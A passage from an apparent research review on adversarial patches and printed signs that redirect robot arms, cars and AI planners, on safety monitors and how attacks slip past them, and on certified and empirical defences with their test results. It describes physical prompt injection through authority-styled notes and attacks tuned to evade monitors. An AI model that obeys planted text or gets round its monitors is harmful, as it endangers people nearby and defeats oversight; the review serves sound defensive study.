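Making a robot do a specific thing is harder than making it fail. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), researchers told a real robot arm to pick up a toy bee and tried to make it pick up a watch instead by using a printed patch. Their method worked in 8 of 15 trials, and an earlier method worked in 4 of 15. The trials show that a printed patch can redirect a robot to an object the attacker chose, but they are weak evidence that the new method is better. If the two methods were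 equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

When the researchers moved such patches between variants of one VLA model, at most 12% worked. But *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports strong transfer across different models, and from simulation to physical settings, without access to the target model. The two results may be compatible, because the 2025 method pushes the model's internal features away from normal instead of towards a chosen object. As with speech recognisers, causing any error is easier than causing a specific one. The evidence for premise 3, that an attack works without access to the model's internals, is therefore stronger for disrupting a robot than for steering it.

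A failed task is not necessarily dangerous, since a robot arm that freezes and one that swings into someone both count as failures. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026), which studied camera faults with no attacker, found that faults with similarly low task success could create quite different physical risks.

### After the patch is gone

Removing a patch doesn't return a robot arm to where it would have been without the patch. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a real arm resumed its task when someone took the patch out of view, and went wrong again when they put it back. But in *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found more lasting effects in simulation, using a patch method by Xu and colleagues, who also proposed a defence.

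Wu and colleagues let a patch mislead the robot for a set time, removed it, and let the same model continue with clean images. They compared this with a random patch of the same size, and with artificial errors as large as those the patch caused and always in one direction. These are the shares of longer tasks that the robot still completed:

| Time after the patch began to affect the robot | Optimised patch | Errors of equal size in one direction | Random patch |
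|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 77.9% | 92.2% | 94.8% |
| 0.4 seconds | 70.7% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| 0.8 seconds | 64.9% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 2 seconds | 36.2% | 87.0% | 95.7% |

Without any disturbance, the robot completed all of these tasks. Other errors of the same size did much less damage, so the optimised patch evidently led the robot into positions that were unusually hard to recover from.

"Hard to recover from" here means only that the robot ran out of time, which was the cause of every failure. No object left the workspace, and with more time the robot might have completed more tasks. The patch was also digital, so these results don't establish how long the effect of a printed one would last.

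The same study shows why a monitor has to be quick. The researchers trained a version of the model to cope with patched images and switched to it at different times, leaving the patch in view. On longer tasks, this version succeeded 47.4% of the time when it took over after 0.4 seconds, but 20.5% of the time after two seconds. A monitor that only has to stop the arm before it hits somebody doesn't need the task to be recoverable, but it has to act at least as quickly.

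### Signs that a robot reads correctly

An adversarial patch makes a model misperceive the scene, but a written sign can mislead a planner that reads it correctly, because the planner cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. Anyone who can write a note can try this, even without knowledge of neural networks.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, put printed notes on a table with fruit, vegetables and coloured baskets, photographed it, and asked three planners what the robot should do. No robot moved. A harmless greeting never caused the error the attacker wanted, and neither did notes that looked like ordinary labels. Notes posing as orders from an authority worked best. The researchers also counted how often each planner mentioned the note in its written explanation:

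| Planner | Mentioned the note | Obeyed it, when mentioned | Obeyed it overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

The planners mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks, so multiplying the first two percentages in each row gives the third, apart from rounding. GPT-4o mentioned the note less often than Gemini, but when it did, it usually followed the note's instructions. A model's written explanation may not reveal everything that influenced it, but these errors at least left a trace in the plan that a monitor could look for.

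The experiment had 5,670 trials, but they were not all independent. It ran each planner ten times on each of 189 combinations of note, command and table layout, with randomness set as low as the settings allowed, so repeats of the same combination would usually give the same answer.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, searched for signs whose wording and appearance would mislead models across many views of a scene. They tested the signs on simulated drones and cars and on a small robot car. The robot car faced an obstacle, so the correct command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly output a command to go in 4.28% of cases. The rate was 87.76% with a printed sign on the obstacle and 92.50% with one beside the route. For InternVL, an open model, the rate rose from 17.40% to 54.29% with the sign on the obstacle and 42.14% with it beside the route. These rates seem to come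 from photographs taken with the car's camera, so they measure wrong commands, not collisions.

In one example, GPT-4o wrote that the car could collide if it moved forward, then concluded from the sign that moving forward was safe. A sharper camera wouldn't correct that mistake and might help the attacker, since Burbano and colleagues think their signs carried over to new scenes better with GPT-4o because it reads text better.

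Burbano and colleagues reject removing all text from the image as a remedy for robots in public places, because a driverless car sometimes has to obey a person holding a sign at roadworks.

### Telling a warning from a distraction

Most experiments on misleading signs count only how often a model obeys them, so a model that ignored every sign would get a perfect score. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether models obey the signs they should.

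Each test combined a scene with an ordinary user instruction and either a helpful message, such as a note that a microwave is out of order, or a misleading one, such as an order for the robot to drop what it is holding. For household robots, 25 scenes with four instructions and four messages each gave 400 combinations, of which 100 were tested. For an image-editing agent, where a helpful message might be a copyright warning, 250 of 2,500 combinations were tested.

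The seven models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller open models, all from 2025 or earlier. Most could read the added text well but often ignored it when planning. In the household scenes, the models generally followed misleading messages more often than helpful ones.

Chang and colleagues' proposed mitigation divides the work into three calls to the same model. One call lists every message and symbol in the picture. Another judges whether each is a legitimate warning or an attempt to divert the task, using rules for that setting. The last writes the plan. These results appear to come from the 250 image-editing cases:

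| Model | Misleading messages followed: alone | With mitigation | Helpful messages followed: alone | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 0.7% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 0.7% | 45.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 91.0% |
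| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek ignored almost everything written in the picture, including the warnings, so a test that used only misleading messages would make them look perfect without any mitigation. A filter tested on the GPT-4o agent removed all embedded instructions, blocking every helpful message as well as every misleading one.

"Followed" here means that measures of text similarity showed the written plan had moved closer to the message than to the user's instruction. A plan can resemble a warning without being safe, so the percentages don't directly measure accidents avoided.

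For a physical test, Chang and colleagues used a robot arm with a GPT-4o planner. A user asked it to put a toy rabbit in a box, without knowing about a handwritten note that said the paint was wet and not to touch. In another scene, a nearby artwork happened to contain words telling people to stop and look around. Three simple rules would give these results:

| Rule | Wet-paint note | Words on the artwork |
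|---|---|---|
| Obey all text | Leaves the toy alone (correct) | Stops for no reason |
| Remove all text | Touches wet paint | Boxes the toy (correct) |
| Judge each message | Correct if the judgement is | Correct if the judgement is |

The unprotected planner ignored the wet-paint note and refused the task because of the artwork, so it did worse than either fixed rule. With the mitigation, it handled both correctly. A poor camera image could still make it fail, because a planner can't follow a handwritten warning that is too blurred to read.

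Chang and colleagues claim that their simulated results reliably carry over to physical systems, but they don't report how many trials they ran on the arm. Their driving example used edited street photographs, and their drone example repeated the rooftop-landing attack from *CHAI*. The physical evidence therefore shows that the mitigation can work, but it isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

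The mitigation also depends heavily on the judging step. If that step classifies a message as legitimate, the planner ignores the user's instruction and follows only the message, so one wrong judgement gives a stranger's sign full control of the plan. Making three calls instead of one also takes longer, which Chang and colleagues acknowledge could be a problem for driving.

### When the monitor shares the robot's camera

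A monitor may be least useful when somebody is attacking the robot, because the attack could fool both at once. The argument for this has four premises:

- A pattern in the scene distorts the robot's camera image or its encoder's output, and the robot acts wrongly.
- The monitor uses the same image or the same encoder output.
- The distortion that misleads the robot also hides the error from the monitor.
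- No other safeguard catches the error.

The trials with real robot arms directly support the claim that a printed pattern can make a robot act wrongly. An operator can check the system's design to see whether the monitor shares the robot's camera or encoder. The most doubtful step in the argument is the inference from a shared input to a shared error, because two models, or one model asked two different questions, can reach different conclusions from the same picture.

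Trinh and colleagues tested that step in simulation, using a VLA model that writes a plan before it moves. Their monitor checked whether the plan agreed with the instruction. Its score is the probability that it rates a random attacked run as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance. The monitor scored 0.996 when they swapped the object named in the plan for another, but between 0.551 and 0.692 when they instead made faint optimised changes to the camera image. They explain that the plan and the movement both come from the same distorted encoding, so the two go wrong together and still agree.

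They then added a check for unusual movements. They report that no combination of the two checks raised the robot's success rate under a stronger attack. But they counted every stopped run as a failure, so no monitor could have raised it. For safety, it matters more how many of the failing runs the monitor would have stopped, which can be worked out from their figures:

| What the monitor scored | Normal runs flagged | Failing runs flagged under attack |
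|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 3.7% | 6% |
| Plan and movement equally | 8.5% | 40% |
| Mostly movement | 9.5% | 55% |
| Movement only | 3.5% | 24% |

The monitor helped, but even the best of these versions missed nearly half of the failures. The version that weighted both signals equally missed 60%. Half of the attacked runs failed, so with that version about 30% of all attacked runs failed without an alarm. Detection got worse when the researchers also optimised the attack to make the movements look normal. All of the attacks were white-box and digital, and Trinh and colleagues say their results don't show that the same changes would survive printing.

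Samarakoon and colleagues found the opposite for written signs. They gave the same model the same photograph again, along with the proposed plan, and asked whether the plan followed the original command. This reduced the attack success rate from 27.0% to 4.1% for GPT-4o, from 29.4% to 2.9% for Gemini and from 5.0% to zero for Qwen. The monitor used the same model and photograph as the planner but still caught most of the errors, probably because the sign hadn't distorted the picture, so the model could still see the baskets and compare the plan with the command.

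Chang and colleagues' study tested both kinds of attack. The judging step on the Qwen model was right 93.2% of the time with readable messages, but between 54.8% and 66.4% of the time with noise optimised against the same model, even though the researchers had aimed the noise at the planner, not the judge. This test was also digital and used edited images, but it is further evidence that sharing a model between planner and judge is more dangerous when the attack distorts the encoding than when it adds a sign.

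Some monitors read the robot model's internal features. *TRAP* (2026) describes two versions of a patch attack. One left features that were clearly different from normal, while the other kept them much closer to normal and still redirected the robot. A monitor trained to spot unusual features would probably catch the first and might well miss the second, but this is inferred from a plot of the features that doesn't include a monitor's results. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) similarly warns that such monitors are designed to detect departures from normal operation, not inputs crafted to look normal.

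These monitors can do worse on real robots even without an attacker. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), monitors trained on the same small number of attempts typically scored 0.86 to 1.00 in simulation but 0.60 and 0.70 on a real robot, where 0.5 is guessing. An improved version scored 0.84 on a real robot, with an uncertainty range of 0.64 to 1.00.

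High scores can also be misleading, because failed attempts tend to run until time is up. *EgoOddball* (2026) cites a study in which elapsed time alone perfectly separated failures from successes. In the same study, another monitor's score fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when it was restricted to the early part of each attempt. An alarm that depends on elapsed time would come too late to prevent most accidents. The same effect may have inflated the detection rates in the table above.

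The remaining premise, that no other safeguard catches the error, is the one a designer can most easily make false. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares what the camera shows with the robot's joint positions and recent movements. If the arm has moved but the picture hasn't changed, the camera feed has probably frozen. In simulation, the system safely stopped the robot in every trial with a frozen feed. It also raised task success from 49.3% to 90.3% when a fixed pattern covered part of the image.

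That pattern appeared only after the robot had recorded some clean images, which the system then used to repair the picture. If a patch were already on the table when the robot started, the system would have no clean images to use. The patch would also move through the camera's view as a real object does, so comparing the picture with the joints might not reveal it. Yu and colleagues didn't optimise the pattern against their monitor, so the 90.3% is better evidence about accidental obstruction than about an attacker.

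Engineers had a general answer to shared failures long before VLA models. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) applies the machinery safety standard ISO 13849-1, which recommends diversity and redundancy so that one cause can't disable every safeguard. It suggests using different neural networks for the robot's camera and its lidar.

A monitor's measured miss rate on ordinary failures may therefore be a poor guide to its performance under attack. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on radio networks, argues that existing guarantees for systems with a monitor assume its errors are either zero or random. An attacker who corrupts the monitor's own inputs breaks that assumption. The chance of an undetected failure is:

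P(robot fails) × P(monitor misses it, given that the robot fails)

Both probabilities have to come from tests with the attack present. None of the patch studies described here put a printed patch in front of a real robot while a monitor was running, so the second probability is unknown for physical patches.

Separate sensors would probably lower it, but only for errors they can detect. A lidar can stop an arm from hitting a person whatever is printed on the table, but it can't detect whether the arm has picked up the wrong bottle.

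## What defences achieve after capture

Most defences against adversarial examples are backed by a measured improvement, which holds only for the attacks tested. A few are backed by a certificate, a proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the output. Researchers have measured both mainly on digital files, although in two 2025 studies they also filmed or photographed the attacks.

### Training on simulated capture

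Expectation over transformation (EOT) prepares an attacker's pattern for many views, and a developer can prepare a classifier in much the same way. During training, software applies random blur, lighting changes or echoes to each example:

Choose θ to minimise E_{(x,y)∼D, t∼T} [ ℓ(f_θ(t(x)), y) ]

θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the model f_θ, (x, y) is an example from the training data D with its correct label, t is a simulated change drawn from T, and ℓ measures the error. In adversarial training, the developer also replaces x with the most damaging altered version the computer can find. Neither method gives a guarantee, and a change missing from T may still cause errors. For instance, retraining a voice detector on simulated room echoes recovered only part of the performance it had lost on re-recorded speech.

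Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied adversarial training to a robot. They retrained only the vision encoder of the robot's VLA model. The training pushed the encoder to give the same output with a patch in view as the original encoder gave without one, and to leave its output for clean images unchanged. The researchers kept generating new patches during training so that the encoder would not simply learn to ignore one of them. These are the robot's failure rates in simulation:

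| Type of task | No patch: before | No patch: after | Optimised patch: before | Optimised patch: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1% | 17.9% | 100% | 39.4% |
| Object | 12.0% | 17.3% | 100% | 58.6% |
| Goal | 26.9% | 22.8% | 100% | 73.9% |
| Long | 48.1% | 49.0% | 100% | 91.2% |

Without a patch, retraining the encoder raises the average failure rate slightly, from 25.3% to 26.8%. With the optimised patch, the robot still fails about two-thirds of the time after retraining. The defence worked much better against patches of random noise, reducing the average failure rate from 46.7% to 27.2%. It therefore looks more useful against unfamiliar objects in view than against an attacker. All the patches were digital, and an attacker who optimised a new patch against the retrained encoder might cause more failures than the table shows.

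### Finding and removing patches

Another approach is to find a patch in the picture and blank it out before the detector runs. Some methods look for unusually busy texture, and others use a second network trained on examples of patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine such defences and two certified ones. The average precision for detecting people, averaged over 11 detectors and many digital attacks, was 30.7 without a defence and about 76 with each of the best three, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard.

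Among the defences, NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet protected the detectors best despite only average accuracy at locating patches. A vendor's figure for how many patches its software finds is therefore a poor guide to how many people or guns the detector still finds.

How well these defences work depends heavily on which patches their developers expected. SAC, for example, barely changed the results for patches designed to look like natural pictures. Retraining SAC on a much larger collection of patches raised average precision from 4.2 to 71.3 against a type of patch that wasn't in the collection, but the same retraining raised it only from 18.3 to 22.4 for another defence, Adyolo.

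Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 types of patch with a phone, from up to 9 metres away and in five levels of light. Defences that had done well on files generally did well here too, but PAD did worse than many of the others because it tended to misidentify people as patches and remove them. PAD also took about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for a live camera. The defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera.

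### Testing by someone who knows the defence

A defence that stops existing patches may fail against one designed to get past it. Adaptive evaluation checks for this by having a tester who knows how the defence works attack the whole system, defence included. Some defences alter each input at random, so optimising against one random draw misleads the attacker about the next. The attack then fails, and the defence looks strong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner averaged over the randomness, much as EOT averages over camera views, and several apparent gains vanished.

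Their result casts doubt on part of Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, in which PAD held up well under adaptive attack. Zheng and colleagues explain that PAD's complexity makes it difficult to optimise against, and they say something similar about the randomness in another defence, DIFFender. Those explanations describe how hard the attack was to run, and a better attack might succeed. They justify less confidence than an explanation of why no successful pattern exists would.

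Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, ran adaptive tests with real clothes. They printed patterns on fabric, had it made into shirts and trousers, and filmed two people turning in a circle. An attack succeeded in a frame if the detector, Faster R-CNN, drew no sufficiently accurate and confident box around the person. Each column shows a different set of clothes:

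| Defence | Clothes made against the undefended detector | Clothes made against the adversarially trained detector | Clothes made against three detectors at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 67.97% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 76.56% | 64.84% |
| LGS (smooths busy texture) | 28.12% | 78.91% | 82.81% |
| IDBD (filters unusual regions) | 25.00% | 50.78% | 69.53% |
| Jedi (finds and fills in patches) | 78.91% | 83.59% | 87.50% |
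| SAC (finds and removes patches) | 96.09% | 67.97% | 96.09% |

Adversarial training looks almost perfect in the first column and poor in the second. The training used only faint digital changes, so its success against the first set of printed clothes is impressive, but that success did not hold against an attacker who planned for the defence.

SAC's results match the undefended detector's exactly, probably because it never detected the clothes as a patch. In digital tests with harmless random patterns on the clothes, SAC lowered average precision from 88.5 to 48.5, presumably by removing the people along with the patterns they wore. Jedi resisted the third set of clothes better than any other defence in the digital tests but came fifth of nine on film. Digital tests can therefore rank defences in the wrong order, just as they can with attacks.

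The percentages match counts out of 128 frames, and only two people wore the clothes, so small differences between defences mean little. The rise from 5.47% to 76.56% is much too large to be explained by the small sample.

### The case against worst-case tests

An adaptive white-box test may greatly overstate the risk from someone who can't inspect or even query the product. A person carrying a gun past a camera has one attempt and probably doesn't know which defence is installed. By that argument, a school choosing a detector should pay more attention to the 5.47% than to the 76.56%.

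The argument applies to fixed security cameras whose output only staff can see, and to monitors on machines inside a closed factory or warehouse. It doesn't apply to upload filters, because users learn something from each refusal, or to cars, because an attacker can rent one. It is weakest for guard models with public weights. Even for a school's detector, it applies only while the vendor keeps the software out of attackers' hands.

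Zhang and colleagues' results support the argument for only some defences. SAC and Jedi failed against clothes designed without knowledge of either defence, so keeping the defences secret would not have helped. LGS and IDBD resisted those clothes but failed against the third set, which the researchers had optimised against an undefended detector, an adversarially trained one and one with a different defence. An attacker may therefore not need to know which defence is installed. However, the attacker knew the underlying detector in both cases. A product with an unfamiliar detector would be harder to attack.

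Operators of closed systems should ask for both the ordinary figure, which measures a defence against attackers who haven't studied it, and the figure for attackers who have. The difference is roughly how much of the protection would disappear if the design leaked.

### Two rounds of masking

Certified defences come with a proven limit on what any attack of a certain kind can do, which avoids the contest between new defences and new attacks. The best-known example for patch attacks is *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), which covers parts of the image with blank masks, runs an ordinary classifier on each masked copy and compares the results.

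Take a picture divided into five rows and five columns, and a patch no larger than two squares by two. Four masks of three squares by three are enough to cover the patch wherever it is:

| | Columns 1 to 3 | Columns 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rows 1 to 3 | Mask A | Mask B |
| Rows 3 to 5 | Mask C | Mask D |

In general, a picture is n squares wide, a patch is up to p squares wide, and there are k mask positions along each side. The masks move in steps of s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ squares, where the brackets mean rounding up, and are m = p + s − 1 squares wide. In this example, s is 2 and m is 3.

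Suppose the picture is violent and somebody has put a patch in the top left corner to make a filter call it safe. Only mask A covers the patch completely, so the attacker may control the answers under the other three. Two possible attacks go like this:

| Step | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mask A | Violent | Violent |
| Mask B | Safe | Violent |
| Mask C | Safe | Violent |
| Mask D | Safe | Safe |
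| Second round | A plus each mask: always violent | D plus A: violent |
| Final answer | Violent | Violent |

In the first attack, mask A gives a minority answer. PatchCleanser keeps A in place, adds each mask in turn and gets "violent" every time, so it accepts A's answer. In the second attack, only mask D disagrees with the majority. Adding A hides the patch and changes D's answer, so PatchCleanser rejects D's answer and returns the majority answer.

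Certifying a picture means checking that the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every mask and every pair of masks, ten combinations in this example. If it does, no patch of the permitted size can change the final answer. A unanimous first-round answer must be correct, as must any answer that passes the second round, because one of the masks in each round hides the patch. If the first-round majority is wrong, the mask that hides the patch is in the minority, and its answer will pass the second round.

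The second round is essential. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses only one round and reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet, against PatchCleanser's 62.1%, for a patch covering 2% of the picture. It covers each possible patch position with k masks and returns the label that appears exactly k times. In the example above, k is 1, and in the second attack "safe" appears exactly once, so this rule would return the wrong answer. The paper's main tests used six masks per position, which makes such an attack harder but doesn't rule it out, so the 75.5% is not a safe lower bound.

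### Certified accuracy and its price

Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test pictures that pass the check. These results are for ImageNet and a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the picture:

| Defence | Correct on clean pictures | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Derandomised smoothing (2020) | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchCleanser (2021) | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE (2024), retested in 2026 | 81.4% | 53.4% |
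| VOT (2024), retested in 2026 | 71.4% | 41.2% |
| MRCert (2026) | 81.3% | 39.5% |

The 2026 figures come from Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*. Their own method certifies fewer clean pictures because it attempts a harder task. Operators don't know which pictures have been attacked, so the method also tries to certify those whose label a patch has already changed. Zhou and colleagues prove that earlier masking methods can never certify such pictures, whereas MRCert can, using up to four masks at once. In a test with digital patches, it certified the correct label for 24.8% of them, while PatchCURE certified none.

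PatchCleanser lowers accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures by less than one percentage point, but it has to run the classifier many times. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, the most accurate setting took 672 milliseconds per picture. A faster setting took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3% of pictures.

The check is also hard to pass when the important detail is small. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of road signs with two normally trained classifiers. One mask could hide the digits on a speed-limit sign, and signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without them. Training the classifiers on masked signs raised the figures to 53.5% and 60.0%. With the defence running, the better classifier correctly classified 93.7% of clean signs, compared with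 99.2% for the normally trained version without a defence.

A gun in a distant hand or a short threat in a screenshot can be small enough for a defence's mask to hide, which leaves a harmless picture. Certified accuracies from ImageNet, where the object often fills much of the frame, may therefore be much higher than safety classifiers would achieve. Many moderation services also give several labels to one picture, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to such classifiers.

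### What a patch certificate assumes

PatchCleanser's standard certificate covers one square patch, in any position and with any content, up to a size the operator has chosen in advance. It assumes that nothing outside the square has changed. Wider certificates are possible but weaker, as Xiang and colleagues found on 500 ImageNet pictures:

| Permitted attack | Certified |
|---|---|
| One square covering 1% of the picture | 68.2% |
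| Any one rectangle covering up to 1% | 49.8% |
| One square covering 2% | 63.2% |
| Two squares covering 1% each | 45.8% |

If a real object exceeds the limits, the guarantee no longer applies, and the output may not show this. In the five-by-five example, no mask completely covers a patch three squares wide and three squares high in the middle of the picture. All four answers could be the same wrong label, and PatchCleanser would return that label after the first round, as though the picture were clean.

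The certificates limit patch size in pixels, but a physical object's size in pixels changes with its distance from the camera. According to *AdvScene*, the effect of a fixed patch depends partly on how large it appears to the camera. A badge 32 pixels wide from 3 metres away is 48 pixels wide from 2 metres and 96 from 1 metre, so a certificate for 32 pixels would stop applying as the wearer came closer. Tilting the badge can also take it over the limit, because a 32-pixel square turned by 45 degrees is 45 pixels across. Zhang and colleagues' clothes covered most of the body, so a certificate for a small patch would not apply to them at close range.

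Capture can also break the assumption that a patch leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Blur spreads the patch's edges, and a bright patch may cause the camera to darken everything else. An operator can allow for some of this by assuming a larger patch size, and can also run the certification check on clean frames from their own camera, which requires no adversarial patch. None of the certified accuracies above comes from such a test.

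### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a classifier against faint changes spread over the whole picture. It adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's 2019 version guarantees that label for any change smaller than a radius:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ turns that share into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value, where colour values range from 0 to 1.

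With σ at 0.25 and p at 90%, the certificate covers changes only up to an R of about 0.32. Turning one black pixel white is a change of 1.73, and a sticker changes far more than one pixel. Darkening a 224 by 224 colour picture by one level out of 255 is a change of about 1.52. Any ordinary photograph of a print will differ from the original file by far more. The classifier may still label the photograph correctly, but the file's certificate doesn't guarantee it.

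Derandomised smoothing adapts the idea to patches. One version classifies many narrow strips of the picture separately and counts the votes. If the strips are 19 pixels wide, a 32-pixel-wide patch can touch at most 50 of 224 strips, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than 100 votes. But each vote depends on only a thin slice of the picture. VOT, a recent method derived from it, is still about ten percentage points less accurate on clean ImageNet pictures than MRCert.

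### More frames and more sensors

Requiring agreement across frames needs no new model, and it may already protect some commercial cars from hiding attacks. It offers no guarantee, because one pattern can fool a detector in most frames. The camera's position also matters. When a person wearing Zhang and colleagues' third set of clothes turned full circle, the adversarially trained detector still found them in about 35% of frames, so a system that reacts to any single detection would probably have caught the wearer. From directly in front, which may be the only view a camera at the end of a corridor gets, those clothes worked more than 80% of the time against every defence.

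Additional sensors help to the extent that the same attack doesn't fool them all. Suppose that, under attack, a camera misses 20% of dangerous cases and a second sensor misses 30%, and that either one can raise the alarm. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 6%. If the second sensor misses everything the camera misses, the pair misses 20%, the same as the camera alone. Either way, the second sensor adds false alarms. If the sensors have false alarm rates of 2% and 3%, and their false alarms are independent, the pair flags 4.9% of harmless cases.

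A second camera is only partly independent of the first, since a printed pattern may be visible to both. Xu and colleagues attacked two VLA models that also use a camera on the robot's wrist, with a separate patch for each view. The patches raised the average failure rate by 62.0 and 31.4 percentage points, compared with 74.7 for the model with one camera. The models differ in other ways, including their training, so the extra camera may not explain the smaller increases. The tests were again in simulation.

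A sensor that works on a different physical principle is a better choice. A metal detector at a school entrance, for example, is unaffected by a pattern on a shirt, though it will also react to harmless metal. Adding a different sensor isn't possible for an upload filter, because its only input is the file.

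## Test protocols that reveal degradation after capture

A developer can test a classifier, with or without a defence, in five main ways. They differ in how much of the path from a real scene to the product's final action they include:

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Digital transformations, such as blur or added echoes | Sensitivity to each simulated change, over many thousands of items | The effect of changes that nobody simulated |
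| Datasets of real photographs or recordings | Errors that come from real cameras, microphones, prints and rooms | Performance in conditions that nobody recorded |
| Simulators | How a whole system reacts, even in situations too dangerous to stage | Errors that depend on the details of a real place |
| Reconstructions of a real scene | Where in that place a given pattern works | Anything the reconstruction leaves out, such as changing light |
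| Trials of the finished product | What the product actually does | Which component failed, and failures too rare to appear in a few trials |

Adding an item to a digital test costs almost nothing, whereas each extra trial of a finished car requires somebody to drive past a sign. It makes sense to use digital tests to choose which physical trials to spend money on, but only if they identify the right ones, and the ballot experiment showed that they may not.

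Some of the best designs combine physical tests with simulation. For example, the stop-sign experiments described earlier fed detection rates from real prints into a driving simulator.

### Printed patches and pasted ones

Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, took printed patches out of the laboratory. Twenty volunteers used their phones to take 1,011 photographs of 60 patches in public places. The patches were appearing attacks, each designed to make one of three detectors report an object such as an apple or a suitcase. The researchers also pasted the same patches digitally into other pictures. These are the shares of patches for which each detector reported an object where the patch was, including patches made for the other two detectors:

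| Detector | Any object: pasted | Any object: photographed | Intended object: pasted | Intended object: photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77% | 38% | 24% | 11% |
| SSD | 65% | 17% | 9% | 2% |
| RetinaNet | 76% | 31% | 27% | 4% |

The difference cannot all be attributed to capture, because the patches also differed in size. The pasted patches covered 5% to 25% of the picture, while the photographed ones generally covered only about 2%, and small patches work less well. For Faster R-CNN and the patches made for it, success with the intended object fell from 50% for pasted patches to 17% for photographed ones. But among patches that covered less than 10% of the picture, success was higher for photographed patches (15%) than for pasted ones (7%), so size may explain much of that fall. Size explains less of the fall in success with any object, because that rate fell from 80%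 to 41% even among the small patches.

The figures for "any object" also lack a control. The detectors often labelled square patches as kites, possibly because both are brightly coloured, and they might have done the same with a harmless poster. Only 15 of the photographs showed a patch at a severe angle, which is too few to establish how patches perform from the side.

For *REAP* (2022), Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues started with real street photographs containing 14,651 road signs. They estimated each sign's angle and lighting, and software used those estimates to paste on a matching patch. *AdvScene* groups REAP with APRICOT as a benchmark based on real capture, but the patches in REAP's benchmark images were never printed or photographed. To check that the pasted patches looked realistic, Hingun and colleagues photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a printed patch.

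They compared REAP with a simpler digital test, which pastes a computer-drawn sign at random onto a background. In both tests, the attacker had full access to the detector. The figures are the shares of correctly detected signs that the detector missed or mislabelled once a patch was added:

| Detector | Patch | Simple digital test | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Small | 73.1% | 39.2% |
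| Faster R-CNN | Large | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | Small | 73.4% | 12.7% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | Large | 52.7% | 4.3% |

The simple test overestimated the attack in every setting. It also did not reliably predict which types of sign were most vulnerable, so an operator couldn't correct it by subtracting a fixed amount. Lighting mattered more than angle. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting adjustment, the attack's success rate rose by 14 percentage points on Faster R-CNN and 23 on YOLOF.

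"REAP: A Large-Scale Realistic Adversarial Patch Benchmark" concludes that patches may be a smaller threat than previously believed. The researchers also made a separate patch for every sign, which raised the attack success rate against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN from 5.1% to 16.0%. They were surprised by how well adversarial training worked and asked for further research before anyone relied on it.

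### Reconstructing a real scene

A photograph shows a patch from one position in one light. *AdvScene* presents a way to test the same patch from thousands of positions in a copy of a real place. The aim is to map the patch's operational envelope:

E = {θ ∈ Θ : S(θ) = 1}

Here θ is one viewing condition, which combines the camera's position, direction and lens settings. Θ is the full range of conditions under test, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds in that condition and 0 if it fails. E is the set of conditions in which the attack works. The researchers estimate E by sampling many conditions and reporting the success rate in each part of the range.

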